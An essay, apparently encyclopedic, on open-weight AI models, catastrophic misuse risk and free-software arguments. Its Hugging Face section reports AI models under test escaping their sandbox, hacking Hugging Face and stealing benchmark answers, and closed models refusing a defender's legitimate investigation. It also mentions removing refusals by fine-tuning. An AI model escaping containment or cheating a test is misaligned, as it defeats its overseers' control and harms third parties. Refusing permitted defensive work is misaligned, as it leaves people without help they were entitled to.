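# Open-weight AI models, catastrophic misuse and software freedom

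## What open-weight release is and what counts as catastrophic misuse

An open-weight model is an artificial intelligence (AI) model whose weights anyone can download, change and run. The weights are the numbers a model learns in training, and they determine what it can do. DeepSeek and Alibaba in China, and Meta and OpenAI in the United States, have released open-weight large language models, which write text and computer code. The developer of a closed model keeps the weights private, and other people use the model through an app or an application programming interface (API), which lets one program send requests to another.

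Open-weight release lets researchers, companies and hobbyists build on models they could not afford to train. It also makes those models permanently available to everyone else. Governments, AI companies and researchers disagree about whether developers should keep releasing increasingly powerful models this way, given that someone might use one to kill people on a mass scale.

### Weights, fine-tuning and levels of access

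A language model turns input text into numbers, multiplies and adds them over many rounds, and predicts the next word. The weights are, roughly, the multipliers. Training starts with random weights and adjusts them repeatedly until the predictions fit a vast body of text. The largest published models have trillions of weights. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion, according to the *Kimi K3 Tech Blog*, the model's announcement by its Chinese developer, Moonshot AI. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the science that drew on nominees from more than 30 countries and international bodies, puts the cost of developing a leading model at hundreds of millions of dollars. Someone who downloads the weights gets the product of that spending as a set of files.

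Fine-tuning is further training of a finished model. It can add skills or change behaviour, and it usually needs only a small fraction of the data and computing power used in the original training. Developers use it, for instance, to teach a model to refuse dangerous requests. Once the weights are public, outsiders can use the same technique to adapt the model to a minority language or to legal drafting, or to remove its refusals.

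Several arrangements fall between a model that never leaves the laboratory and one that anyone can copy. Bengio and colleagues set them out as a scale, which the following table condenses.

| Level of access | What outsiders can do | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Internal only | Nothing | Flamingo (Google) |
| Hosted app | Use the model through the developer's own product | Midjourney v7 |
| API | Build the model into other software | Claude 4 (Anthropic) |
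| API with fine-tuning | Adapt the model on the developer's servers | GPT-5 (OpenAI) |
| Open-weight | Download, run and modify the model | DeepSeek R1, Llama 4 (Meta) |
| Weights, data and code, with limits on use | Also study how the developer made it | BLOOM (BigScience) |
| Weights, data and code, without limits | Do all of this for any purpose | OLMo (Ai2) |

The first four levels count as closed. The large step is from the fourth level to the fifth, where the model starts running on machines the developer does not control.

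### Why open-weight is not the same as open-source

In software, "open source" means that users get the source code and the right to run, change and redistribute it for any purpose. In AI, people often use the term for any downloadable model. Lambert (2026), in the Harvard lecture *Open Language Models*, distinguishes open-weight models, which release only the trained weights, from open-source models, which also come with their training data and code so that others can replicate them. Open-source models are rare by that standard. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) checked sixteen notable open releases and found that none supplied the information about training data that the Open Source Initiative asks for in the standard definition it maintains.

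The other difference is in the licences. The open-source definition does not allow a licence to exclude any field of activity, so a model whose terms forbid military use is not open source, however easy it is to download. Such terms are also hard to enforce. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) cites allegations that Meta's models were used in Chinese military work, which Meta's licence prohibited.

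The distinction matters for the argument from software freedom because much of what companies market as open falls short of what that tradition demands. It matters less for misuse because a person can run and fine-tune a model without seeing the training data, which is why Özcan and colleagues treat the weights as the component that policy should focus on.

### What a developer gives up on publication

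Every request to a closed model passes through computers run by the developer or a business partner, who can watch for suspicious use, limit how much each customer uses the model, and block accounts. *Beyond Release* (Solaiman, Bommasani and colleagues, 2025) contrasts this with a model on a user's own hardware, which outsiders can barely monitor, if at all.

Safeguards are the measures developers take against misuse. Some, such as filters, monitoring and account bans, operate outside the model, and anyone who runs a private copy can leave them out. Developers train refusals into the model itself, so a downloaded copy includes them, but users can try to remove them. Tamper resistance is how well a safeguard in a downloaded model withstands such attempts. Closed models are also vulnerable, and Bengio and colleagues report that attackers still get past the defences of leading systems at a high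 rate. But the operator of a closed model can notice an attack and respond to it.

A developer who releases a model's weights also loses the ability to correct flaws discovered later for all users at once, as the developer of a closed model can. The developer can only publish a corrected version and hope that people switch to it, and those who found the flaw useful have no reason to switch.

The developer also cannot take the model back. Download sites such as Hugging Face and GitHub can delete their copies, which Bengio and colleagues consider a significant barrier to casual wrongdoers, but this does little against a determined person who can find a copy that somebody else saved. A company that holds a model back too long loses the benefits of earlier release but can still publish it, whereas a company that publishes too early cannot reverse the decision. Before release, the company's assessment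 also has to allow for what other people may later add to the model, including fine-tuning methods that nobody has invented yet.

Users see the same permanence as an advantage. A hospital or laboratory with its own copy knows that no supplier can change the model, raise its price or switch it off.

### Catastrophic misuse and neighbouring dangers

Catastrophic misuse is the deliberate use of a model to cause mass death, or damage on a national or global scale. Discussion centres on disease agents created with a model's help and cyberattacks on systems that whole countries depend on. The model need not do the entire job. The relevant measure is uplift, which is how much more a person can accomplish with the model than without it. A model that repeats what any library holds gives little uplift, even on a deadly subject. A decision about release depends on marginal risk, which is the danger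 the release adds beyond what closed models, existing open models and other tools already create.

Özcan and colleagues wrote in July 2025 that the world had not yet seen widespread catastrophic misuse of open-weight models, and warned against taking this as evidence of safety. The lack of such misuse is some evidence about the safety of the models available then, but much weaker evidence about the safety of stronger ones.

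Using AI for fraud, blackmail or non-consensual sexual images is a different kind of problem from catastrophic misuse. Bengio and colleagues regard such abuse as well documented, though systematic figures on how common it is remain scarce. These harms can wreck a victim's life, but each case is limited in extent. Police and legislators can also learn from the early cases, which nobody can count on doing with an engineered pandemic.

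Existential catastrophe, at the other end of the scale, means human extinction or a permanent loss of most of humanity's prospects. Most imaginable acts of catastrophic misuse would fall short of it. An attack that killed ten million people would rank among the worst crimes in history, but more than 99 percent of humanity would survive. A moral argument for restricting releases can rest on the risk of such an attack alone, but one that appeals to humanity's survival works only if there is some real chance of existential catastrophe.

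Loss of control differs from misuse in that the adversary is the AI system itself, and the person who started it may have meant no harm. Bengio and colleagues use the term for AI systems operating outside anyone's control, with no clear path to regaining it. Publishing a model's weights matters here too, because nobody can then shut down every copy. But the remedies differ, since screening out malicious users does not stop a model from acting against a well-meaning one. The two categories overlap when someone deliberately sets a system running to do damage and then cannot stop it.

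### A short history of releases

The argument is older than the current models. In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a text generator, but withheld the full version because it feared misuse. It published larger versions over the following months and the complete weights that November. This was an early staged release, in which a developer first gives access to selected users and publishes the weights later, if at all. Meta tried something similar in February 2023 with LLaMA, which researchers could apply to use. About a week later someone posted the weights online, and in July Meta published the successor, Llama 2, for general download. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, which performed about as well as OpenAI's o1 on several tests. OpenAI followed in August 2025 with gpt-oss, its first open-weight language models since GPT-2. Moonshot AI published the weights of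 Kimi K3 on 27 July 2026, conceding that the model still trailed the best closed ones, and the Chinese company Zhipu released GLM-5.3 in August.

### Where open-weight models stand in December 2026

Chinese companies make most of the strongest open-weight models. *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety* (Hedlin, 2026) names models from Zhipu, Moonshot, DeepSeek and Alibaba. At the beginning of December, the strongest was Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, which is Kimi K3 after much further training (Moonshot AI, *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog*). The strongest American model was Amazon's Ergo.

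Open-weight models are usually compared with closed ones by capability lag, the time between a closed model reaching a level of ability and an open-weight model matching it. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) calculates the lag from a single index of test scores, counting from the first day a publicly available closed model scored as high as the open-weight model. On 3 December 2026, Kimi K3.1 Pro had 337 points, and the best closed model, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, had 368. An earlier Anthropic model had reached Kimi's level 93 days before. The open-weight model Ergo, with 323 points, was 177 days behind. These lags grow daily until the next release. Kimi K3.1 Pro was only 64 days behind when its weights were released on 4 November. At their releases, Kimi K3 was 95 days behind and DeepSeek R1 was 130 days behind.

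Other measurements give longer lags. Epoch AI, a research group that combines many tests into one scale, found an average lag of four months since January 2026. The choice of tests seems to matter a lot. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 tests posted in 2026, put the lag at four to six months on tests whose questions are public and eight to ten months on tests whose questions are secret. One likely explanation is that developers can tune a model, on purpose or by accident, to questions they have seen. If so, the public tests overstate how capable open-weight models are. Raschka adds that companies may have reached a given score with unreleased models well before the public dates. Three months is therefore best read as the low end for general ability. The lag also varies by skill, and Hedlin cites an official British estimate of four to seven months for hacking.

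Downloading a model of this size is easier than running it. vLLM's *Kimi K3 Is Here* (2026), a guide from the makers of a widely used program for running models, says that Kimi K3 barely fits on a single machine with eight of Nvidia's B300 chips, and that it needs at least sixteen B200 chips. Hyperstack, a cloud company, ran it on 32 older H100 chips, which it priced at $64 an hour. Buying those chips would cost about $800,000 at the price of $25,000 each that Solaiman and colleagues gave in early 2025. The largest models therefore can't run on home computers, but a small organisation can rent the hardware to run them. Much smaller models, including cut-down versions of R1, run on an ordinary personal computer but are less capable.

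People hold four broad positions on whether developers should keep publishing such models. Advocates of software freedom hold that people should be able to run, study, change and share AI models as they can other free software. Others defend open release for its effects, arguing that it keeps a few companies or governments from controlling AI and helps defenders as well as attackers. Those who put survival first answer that no freedom or profit justifies publishing a model that could help to end humanity. A more cautious group rejects any general rule and would judge each release by how much the model adds to the danger and the benefits.

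## The case from software freedom

The oldest of these positions comes from the free software movement, which Richard Stallman, a programmer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, started in 1983. *Your digital life isn't yours* (Self, 2025) traces the movement to a printer that kept jamming. Stallman wanted to make the printer's software warn people about jams but could not get its source code, the text that programmers write. A programmer at another university had a copy but had signed an agreement not to share it. Stallman concluded that people should control the software they use, and in 1985 he set up the Free Software Foundation to promote that view.

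### Why freedom covers any purpose

The movement's definition appears in the GNU Project's *What is Free Software?*, published by the group Stallman formed to write a free operating system. A program is free if its users may:

- run it as they wish, for any purpose (freedom 0)
- study how it works and change it (freedom 1)
- share copies (freedom 2)
- share their changed versions (freedom 3)

"Free" refers to liberty, not price, so companies may sell free software. The GNU Project considers a program unjust if it lacks any of the four freedoms, because the developer then controls the program and so has power over the people who depend on it.

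Freedom 0 lets users run a program for any purpose, so the developer may not exclude armies, businesses or anyone else. Stallman, in *Why programs must not limit the freedom to run them*, defends this partly on practical grounds. People disagree about which uses are ethical. For example, the animal-rights group PETA proposed a licence against uses that cause pain to vertebrates, whereas Stallman supports medical experiments on animals. An operating system has hundreds of components, and if each author banned something different, users would have to check all the licences before starting a task. Stallman expects that most would give up and use proprietary software. He also thinks developers should not have this power at all, just as pen makers should not control what others write, even if somebody writes an order to torture a dissident. The state can still prosecute fraud committed with free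 software.

In *Free Software Is Even More Important Now*, the GNU Project holds that someone who keeps a program for private use mistreats nobody, but that it is wrong to give people a program without the freedoms that define free software. Stallman also accepts that developers choose which features to build and need not add ones that lend themselves to uses they dislike. Under these principles, an AI company could keep a model to itself or train it without material on weapons, but it could not publish the model with conditions on use. The movement also objects to services that do people's computing on a company's server, which is how companies sell access to closed models.

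Safeguards are harder to reconcile with the definition. A program that arbitrarily rejects some inputs can still be free, but only because users may remove the code responsible. By the same reasoning, a model that refuses dangerous requests is free only if users may train the refusals away, and a developer who made that impossible would be restricting freedom 1. The freedoms must also be irrevocable, so the movement considers the permanence of a release a condition of freedom, even though it troubles people who worry about misuse.

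### What the Foundation asks of machine learning

The Foundation wants more than a model's weights to be free. In a statement quoted in FOSS Force's *Is AI Compatible With Free Software?* (2025), it said that a machine-learning application is not free unless all its training data, and the scripts that process the data, respect the four freedoms. Two of its staff explained the reasoning in a 2025 conference talk, *FSF's criteria for free machine learning applications*. They argued that users need to be able to retrain the model from scratch because, as far as they knew, fine-tuning cannot remove a bias introduced by the original training. They also said that they were not machine-learning experts and that the criteria were unfinished.

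They were firmer about exceptions, holding that a system is either free or nonfree. When someone asked whether the criteria might cover environmental damage, they replied that they could no longer call a system free if it carried any added limit, even one that would benefit the world. The same reasoning rules out an exception for dangerous models.

Yet the Foundation says that using some nonfree systems could be ethically excusable. Its statement gives the example of a diagnostic tool that is nonfree because publishing the medical records it was trained on would violate patients' privacy. The Foundation thus accepts that protecting other people can justify withholding part of a system, but it has not extended that reasoning to dangerous capabilities. In March 2026, according to TagTeam's *FSF Requests Anthropic to Release AI Models Under Free License* (2026), it urged Anthropic and other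 developers to give users their trained models, training settings and source code under a free licence.

### Control, expression and knowledge

These rules rest on the idea that people who cannot change a tool are subject to whoever can. Self gives the example of an American farmer who owns a John Deere tractor but cannot repair it because its software is proprietary. Audrey Tang's *Software Freedom as Civic Care* applies the idea to AI. Tang, formerly Taiwan's digital minister, describes how Tang's father consulted ChatGPT about a medical problem and received increasingly fanciful treatment suggestions. The family replaced it with an assistant they ran themselves, in a group chat where relatives could see the conversation and correct the system within minutes. Tang had earlier worked on Apple's Siri for six years, and says the engineers cared deeply about users but users still had no way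 to fix anything.

One family's experience shows what control means in practice and that it need not require the most powerful model available, though it can't show that local models give better medical advice. Tang's system runs on a small computer at home, while the largest open-weight models need a rack of expensive chips. Siegel (2026) similarly concedes in *I argued with the father of open source for 2 years* that much of what the world needs from open AI probably does not require the most advanced models. The argument from control therefore supports having good open models more strongly than it supports publishing every model.

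Another argument is that publication is a form of expression. In Open Future's *Code is speech, and speech is free* (2023), Zuzanna Warso argues that models communicate ideas and that restricting their distribution interferes with free expression. The First Amendment to the US Constitution and Article 10 of the European Convention on Human Rights protect that freedom. Warso accepts that governments may limit it, but only in proportion to a risk for which they have concrete evidence. Similarly, Blackman argues in *The Right to Code and Share Arms* (2020) that the First Amendment protects computer files for gun parts even though criminals could use them.

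Lawyers disagree about whether this covers weights. *There Is No General First Amendment Right to Distribute Machine-Learning Model Weights* (Rozenshtein, 2024) argues that people use source code to express ideas to one another, whereas weights function mainly as instructions for a machine. Lawfare's *AI Safety Laws Are Not (Necessarily) a First Amendment Problem* adds that no human writes the weights or can read them. Another Lawfare article argues instead that American laws aimed at language models regulate pure speech and should face strict scrutiny, the courts' most demanding test. In *Governing AI R&D*, Mark and Scher (2025) think the First Amendment probably does not protect weights, but they still classify restrictions on open release as a prior restraint, a ban imposed before publication, which American courts seldom allow.

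The objection about readability seems strong to the extent that the argument depends on weights conveying ideas to people. Even if the courts rejected the objection, the First Amendment would only limit what governments may forbid, and a company would still need its own reason to publish.

Siegel, a computer scientist who worked next door to Stallman in the 1980s, recalls Stallman's view that software embodies knowledge, so a company that hides its software hides knowledge. Siegel compares AI to a library and asks whether anyone would tolerate a few companies buying up every library and deciding which books people could read. Critics answer that a model provides a capability that a research paper only describes. Siegel grants the difference but replies that society does not classify physics because someone might misuse it. Governments do classify some physics, however, including the design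 of nuclear weapons, so his comparison does not settle whether some models should be classified too.

Jeremy Howard, a machine-learning researcher, gave this argument its best-known form in *AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment* (2023). He was responding to a proposal that governments set safety standards for the most advanced models and perhaps license their development. Howard argued that nobody can guarantee a general-purpose model will do no harm, just as nobody can guarantee this of a computer or a pen. Regulators who insist on a guarantee must therefore keep the model itself from the public and allow only a narrow service, while people inside the companies can still study the full model, modify it and use it to build better ones. If AI becomes extremely powerful, he argued, this would divide society into "haves" and "have-nots". He compared this to the centuries before the Enlightenment,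 when most societies restricted education and power to an "elite few". He proposed regulating harmful applications instead of model development.

Parts of the essay are dated, including its argument that there was no need to hurry. In support, Howard cited a forecast that put the chance of transformative artificial general intelligence by 2043 below one percent, which now looks too low. The argument about unequal access doesn't depend on that forecast, and becomes more pressing if AI advances quickly. The comparison with education and the vote is a bigger problem. Howard trusts wide access because "most people are not Bad Guys", but being in the majority doesn't protect people from someone who releases a pathogen in the way it protects them from a malicious voter. Howard predicted that the many well-meaning users would identify and counter such threats, but the idea of freedom doesn't guarantee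 that they will.

### From code to weights

The four freedoms were written for programs, and it is not obvious how they apply to model weights, which are numbers. The GNU Project defines source code as the preferred form of a program for making changes. For an ordinary program, this is the text programmers edit, but for a model it could be either the weights, which people fine-tune, or the training data the developer used to produce them.

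Debian, a volunteer project that makes a free operating system, argued about this in May 2025. Stoutner (2025), in a message to Debian's mailing list, regarded training data as one of the preferred forms for modifying a model and wanted it for any model in Debian's main collection. Models without it could go in the section for nonfree software. Another contributor, in *Non-LLM example where we do not in practice use original training data* (2025), pointed to spam filters. People train them on their own email, often don't keep all the messages, and later modify the trained filter directly. This example shows that people sometimes prefer to change the weights, but it doesn't answer the Foundation's objection that fine-tuning can't make every change a user might want.

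The security expert Bruce Schneier, quoted by FOSS Force, considers training data to be a neural network's source code. The Open Source Initiative asks only for detailed information about the data, and Mozilla found that prominent open releases supply less than that. Licences can also keep a release from being open. Llama 2's terms required companies with more than 700 million monthly users to ask Meta for permission, which it could refuse. Siegel calls the models that companies celebrate as open "magic numbers you can run but cannot explain", and notes that the companies have not promised to publish their next ones.

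Supporters can reply that partial freedom is still worth having. The table below compares what a typical open-weight release allows with what the free software movement asks for.

| Freedom | What published weights allow | What may be missing |
|---|---|---|
| 0. Run | Running the model without contacting the developer | Permission for every use and every user |
| 1. Study and change | Examining the weights and fine-tuning them | Training data and code for retraining from scratch |
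| 2. Share copies | Passing on the files | A licence without extra conditions |
| 3. Share changed versions | Publishing a fine-tuned model | Permission to drop the original restrictions on use |

The middle column covers most of what matters to a hospital or a family like Tang's, but also most of what someone planning an attack would want. A developer that publishes only the weights therefore gives up all control over the model but provides only part of the freedom the movement asks for.

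### Developers who want to forbid harm

Some open-source developers reject freedom 0 because they do not want to help people do terrible things. *The ethics of open source licenses* describes how Seth Vargo learned that the US immigration agency ICE was using Vargo's code while separating parents from their children. In September 2019 Coraline Ada Ehmke released the Hippocratic License, which lets people use software freely except to endanger or harm others. In an article for LeadDev, Ehmke recounts that Bruce Perens, who wrote the original definition of open source, objected that nobody could define a universal set of ethics, let alone put one in a licence.

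Ben Werdmuller, in *I don't want my software to kill people*, states the moral complaint most directly. A developer may write a library for a peaceful purpose and later find it in a military drone, and open-source principles give the developer no say in this. Werdmuller thinks the movement has considered the freedom of people who use software but neglected the people they use it on. Matthew Garrett (2019), also a free-software developer, observed that the movement's licences stop a neighbour from restricting the code but not from using it to take away other people's more basic freedoms.

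"Responsible AI" licences (RAIL) apply this thinking to models. The group behind RAIL points out that the same tool might help diagnose cancer or run a surveillance system, and that developers lose control over how it is used once they release it. Its licences list forbidden uses, and anyone who passes the model on must impose the same restrictions on the next user. In *Open RAIL M Unclear* (2023), a licensing specialist examined one version and wondered how far it was meant for expressing ethical concern and how far for pursuing offenders.

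In April 2026 the Free Software Foundation called these licences nonfree and unethical. In a post quoted at length in a Slashdot story that month, its licensing and compliance manager objected to the restrictions, and also argued that a company could adopt such a licence, advertise its ethics and keep all its power over users, because the licences do not require developers to provide the training inputs, settings, trained model and source code that users need for control. The post also argues that denying people a program prevents them from using it for the common good. It recommends supporting free tools and using copyleft, which requires modified versions to remain free. Self, in *Free Software* (2025), calls restricted programs "proprietary software with a cause" and tells developers who oppose surveillance or oil drilling to organise politically instead.

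Stallman also replies that such terms would not work. Licences depend on courts, and a state that tortures people will ignore the licence and have any lawsuit dismissed. Such terms may still influence companies that fear being sued. But someone willing to commit mass murder will not be deterred by copyright law, so the Foundation is right that licence terms offer very little protection against catastrophic misuse.

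If no licence can restrain a murderer after a model is released, that is a good argument against ethical licences but a poor one for releasing dangerous models. The developer's main chance to restrain such a person is then before release, because keeping the weights private can work even against people who ignore the law, as long as the weights are not stolen.

The movement's own principles also give some support to the dissenters. In *Freedom or Power?*, the GNU Project argues that choosing any licence one likes for a program is a form of power rather than a freedom. FSFLA's *Against Software Tyranny* quotes the distinction between freedom, which is being able to make decisions "that affect mainly you", and power, which is being able to make decisions that affect others more. By that test, using a model to start an epidemic is an exercise of power, and publishing a model that makes it much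 easier may be one too. The legal scholar Lawrence Lessig, long an ally of the movement, has also come to see the most powerful models as a special case. Stallman would presumably leave such crimes to the law, as with fraud. Prosecution works tolerably well against fraud because the police can catch offenders and courts can order them to repay victims, but prosecution after an engineered pandemic would come too late for the people it had killed.

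## The case from competition, shared control and defence

Many people defend open-weight release without claiming that anyone has a right to software. They think publishing models spreads the benefits of AI more widely, keeps a few suppliers from controlling it and leaves people better protected. Because they support openness for its results, their case depends on evidence, and they should oppose a release that would do more harm than good. The free software movement holds freedom 0 as a principle, so it does not have to show that each release turns out well.

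### The letter of July 2026

In the summer of 2026 the US government was debating whether to restrict Chinese open-weight models, which had improved rapidly. On 24 July Microsoft published *Open Weights and American AI Leadership*, an open letter urging the government not to. *Jensen Huang just used his first ever X post* (Lichtenberg, 2026) counted roughly 25 signatories that day, including Nvidia, Meta, IBM and Hugging Face. Axios' *Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI* reported that Google and OpenAI, which mostly sell closed models, joined over the weekend. By 3 August, more than 270 companies and organisations had signed.

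Anthropic had not signed the letter. Axios' *Anthropic's lonely island* (2026) called it the only frontier laboratory to decline. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published the company's reply on 27 July. He agreed with much of the letter but denied that Anthropic had ever advocated a ban. The reply helps show which of the letter's claims are in dispute.

Amodei accepts the argument about access. A start-up or university that builds on a published model does not have to pay a leading developer's price for every task. The gain may be largest in poorer countries. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) describes how organisations without specialised AI chips can download smaller versions of a model, run them on ordinary servers and adapt them to local needs. The weights are free, but *Demystifying the Mythos or Disrupting Bugonomics?* (2026), which examines the economics of finding software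 flaws, points out that users pay for hardware, engineering and maintenance instead of a supplier's fees.

The signatories also expect more competition, since many companies can offer services built on the same model and developers of closed models must then offer something better or cheaper. *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* (2025) cites evidence from one marketplace, where the shares of open and closed models moved with their relative prices and abilities, which is consistent with customers treating the two as substitutes. Amodei agrees that open weights strengthen competition, at least for some uses. But this competition lasts only while some company or government finds it worthwhile to pay for new models and give them away. Artzi (2026), in *Open models, narrow interests, hard questions*, notes that open-source software thrives on contributed labour, whereas training a model also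 takes costly hardware and energy.

Customers who run their own copy of a model can also keep their data on their own machines and decide when to change versions, although *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (2026) notes that they take on the maintenance too. Those who depend on a supplier can lose access to a model, as happened in June 2026. Amazon alerted the White House to a way around the safeguards on Anthropic's Fable 5, and the government barred all foreign nationals from using that model and its less restricted counterpart, Mythos 5. According to the Stimson Center's *We Can’t Let the Mythos Moment Consolidate AI Power* (2026), complying was so complicated that Anthropic withdrew both models entirely. They stayed offline for nearly three weeks, during which a company running an open-weight model on its own computers would have carried on working.

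Scientists face the same risk. *Critical Model Lifecycle Dependency for Scientific Progress* (2026) found OpenAI models in 95 percent of the papers that used closed models, so one change to OpenAI's prices or access can disrupt a large share of a field's experiments.

The argument from transparency is more contested. The signatories expect outside researchers to examine published models, find weaknesses and develop safeguards, as programmers do with open-source software. The comparison works better for finding flaws than for fixing them. People who hold the weights can run tests that a company might not allow on its servers, but people who want to misuse a flawed model can keep the old version. Amodei rejects the claim that open weights necessarily make safeguards easier to develop, and thinks the opposite at least as likely.

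The signatories concede that the risks of open weights are "real and distinct", that a developer loses control of weights on release, and that modified versions are hard to trace or reverse. They still conclude that prohibition is the wrong response and ask policymakers to avoid "premature restrictions". They do not explain what would make a restriction timely, which is the most important question for a model that could help someone cause a catastrophe.

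### The Hugging Face breach

The letter responds to the problem of irreversibility by arguing that closed models are not safe by default either. Outsiders can break into or misuse them, and the models can fail in ways nobody outside the company sees. The signatories add that defenders need models comparable to those of attackers. An incident earlier that month seemed to illustrate both points.

OpenAI (2026) tested how well GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable unreleased prototype could attack computer systems. To measure their full ability, it had reduced the models' refusals and left off its usual filters. The test, ExploitGym, consisted of 898 tasks derived from real software flaws, according to Willison's *OpenAI’s accidental cyberattack against Hugging Face is science fiction that happened* (2026). The models had no direct internet access, but they got online by finding and exploiting an unknown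 flaw in software connected to the test environment. They identified Hugging Face as a possible source of the answers, broke into its systems and took the answers from a database.

Hugging Face detected the intrusion without knowing who was behind it. According to its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, staff first tried to analyse more than 17,000 recorded events with leading closed models, but the providers' safeguards blocked the requests because they could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker. The staff then ran GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from Zhipu, on their own machines. They did in hours what would usually take days, and the stolen passwords in the records never left their network. Brookings' *Why open-weight models are crucial for American AI leadership* (2026) identifies the models that refused as Anthropic's Claude Opus and Fable.

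OpenAI announced on 21 July that its models were responsible. It said its own security team had discovered the unusual activity. But people familiar with the investigation told Reuters that the company noticed only after the FBI had learned of the breach, according to Axios' *OpenAI's Hugging Face hack is a cybersecurity warning shot* (2026).

Supporters of open models saw the incident as vindication. Andrew Ng wrote in *When Guardrails Go Wrong* that a closed model had launched the attack, other closed models had failed to help, and an open one had assisted the defence. Nvidia's *Industry Leaders Unite in Open Secure AI Alliance* announced a coalition that wants policymakers to treat open models as "defensive assets, not liabilities". Sherman (2026) pointed out in *What the OpenAI-Hugging Face incident reveals about US-China AI interdependence* that a ban on Chinese models would have denied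 Hugging Face the model it used.

Uren (2026), in *Knives Are Out for Open-Weight AI Models*, accepts that open-weight models filled a gap here, but warns that the breach also shows what people could do with such models once they become as good at hacking as OpenAI's. Uren expected that to happen soon. OpenAI had turned off its models' safeguards, and anyone can do the same to an open-weight model. Artzi adds that Hugging Face at least had a company to hold responsible. OpenAI could also deactivate the prototype and block its own researchers from using it, which no developer can do with a model that strangers have downloaded.

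These readings are compatible. The breach shows that keeping weights private is not enough to make a model safe, but it does not show that publishing them would have been safer. The breach happened because the models were not contained during a test, and a careful developer would run similar tests before publishing weights.

The Hugging Face incident also gives only limited support to the claim that defenders need tools equal to the attackers'. *Hugging Face says it resorted to a Chinese AI model* (Forlini, 2026) quotes a report that GLM-5.2 was on a par with GPT-5.5, an older model than the ones that carried out the attack. Hugging Face needed a competent model that would do the work on its own machines, but it didn't need the strongest model in the world. Nvidia credits GLM-5.2 with helping to contain the intrusion, but in its disclosure Hugging Face credits the model only with the analysis.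 Hugging Face also wrote that its experience was "not an argument against safety measures on hosted models".

Closed developers could instead give trusted defenders access to models with fewer restrictions. OpenAI admitted Hugging Face to such a programme after the breach. Yadav (2026), in *Why OpenAI's Hugging Face Hack is Part of a Wider Problem*, objects that this will not help the next target, which nobody can identify in advance. Anthropic's programme, Project Glasswing, covered roughly 150 organisations, but Hugging Face had not qualified. A hospital in Nairobi or Jakarta would have had even less chance of qualifying. The objection is a good one against small, invitation-only schemes, but developers could partly answer it by admitting many more defenders.

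Whether open models generally help defenders more than attackers is an empirical question, and the answer may differ between fields. A company can sometimes repair vulnerable software within hours. In biology, Amodei fears that a capable model could help someone weaponise a virus quickly, while a defence would take years to develop and deliver. The letter's argument about defenders covers only cybersecurity, so it does not address this fear.

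### The danger of concentrated power

Supporters of openness also see a danger in closed models that work as intended, because if a few companies or governments hold the strongest AI, everyone else has to rely on their good behaviour. Konwinski (2026), in *Concentration of power in AI is a risk, not a solution*, argues that "good intentions are not a governance system" and compares open science to democracy, which is also based on distrust of concentrated power.

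Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, argued for open models in a talk at the United Nations, transcribed in *On the importance of Open Source AI* (Belshaw, 2026). People increasingly get their information through AI assistants, and LeCun thinks no assistant can be unbiased. If a handful of American and Chinese companies supply all the assistants, he argued, those companies' biases will reach everyone. He therefore wants open models that each country or community can adapt, for the same reason that people need a varied press.

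Another version of the argument concerns political control. The Stimson Center warns that governments can use safety rules to punish companies they dislike. The restrictions on Fable and Mythos came soon after a public clash between Anthropic and the US government over military uses of AI, which raised suspicions about the motive. Foreign customers also learned that the US government could cut off their access. The Stimson Center favours repairing vulnerable systems over limiting who may use the best models, though it accepts that temporary limits on Mythos may have been right.

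A group with a large enough lead in AI might seize power and keep it permanently, which could be an existential catastrophe even if everyone survived. A policy that reduced the risk of an engineered pandemic by handing unchecked power to one government might therefore be no safer overall.

Amodei shares the fear of concentrated power but draws a different conclusion. His main worry is that an authoritarian government will build the strongest AI and use it for permanent military superiority or extreme repression. Such a government could train its model in secret, so he thinks it does not matter whether its models are open. This limits the case for openness, because publication spreads only the models that owners choose to publish, and an owner who wants to dominate others has little reason to publish the best one.

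### What open weights can disperse

Computing hardware sets another limit. Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71 percent of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, up from 63 percent in early 2024. Even OpenAI and Anthropic depend on these and other cloud partners, which own virtually all the computing capacity the two developers use, according to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation*.

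Someone who has a model's weights but little hardware can use the model but cannot build its successor. *Commons-Governed Artificial Intelligence* (2026) says a typical release redistributes "an artifact without redistributing the capacity to produce or contest it". In *Open Questions On Open Weights*, on his blog Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander thinks owning one's AI could make the difference between "free yeomen" and "corporate serfs", but notes that having the weights does not make someone a leading laboratory.

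Use is unequal as well. A company with a million chips can run far more copies of the same model than a university with sixteen, and this matters more as AI systems do a larger share of the world's work. *Critical Model Lifecycle Dependency for Scientific Progress* reports that in 2026, use of the largest open-weight models in research papers was more concentrated than use of any other type of model. However, *The Open-Weight Paradox* cites a Stanford estimate that running a system as good as GPT-3.5 became over 280 times cheaper between November 2022 and October 2024. Falling costs eventually put a given level of ability within reach of more people, but meanwhile the owners of the most hardware move on to better models.

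Open weights limit the power of model suppliers more than the power of hardware owners. If a company raises its prices, slants its model's answers or cuts a customer off, the customer can move to an open-weight model and run it with any cloud provider. This protection requires open models that are good enough for the customer's work, but it doesn't obviously require publishing the most dangerous current model.

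### Who profits from each policy

Nearly everyone in this dispute has something to gain. OpenAI and Anthropic sell access to models that only they control. They received over 60 percent of the venture capital committed to American start-ups in the first half of 2026, according to Axios' *Open-source AI push could create troubles for venture capital* (2026). Investors valued Anthropic at $965 billion in May, and it was preparing to sell shares to the public. Free alternatives threaten both companies' valuations. According to Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* (2026), critics such as David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, warn of regulatory capture, in which established companies use safety rules to keep out competitors.

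On the other side, Nvidia sells chips to companies that train and run models, so it benefits when there are more such companies. Artzi adds that Nvidia would benefit from a market with many customers, none of them strong enough to develop its own chips. Cloud companies can rent out computers to run models that somebody else paid to train, and Hugging Face has built its business around sharing models. Academics also have an interest. Artzi, a Cornell professor who also works for Google DeepMind, calls open models a lifeline for research, including his own.

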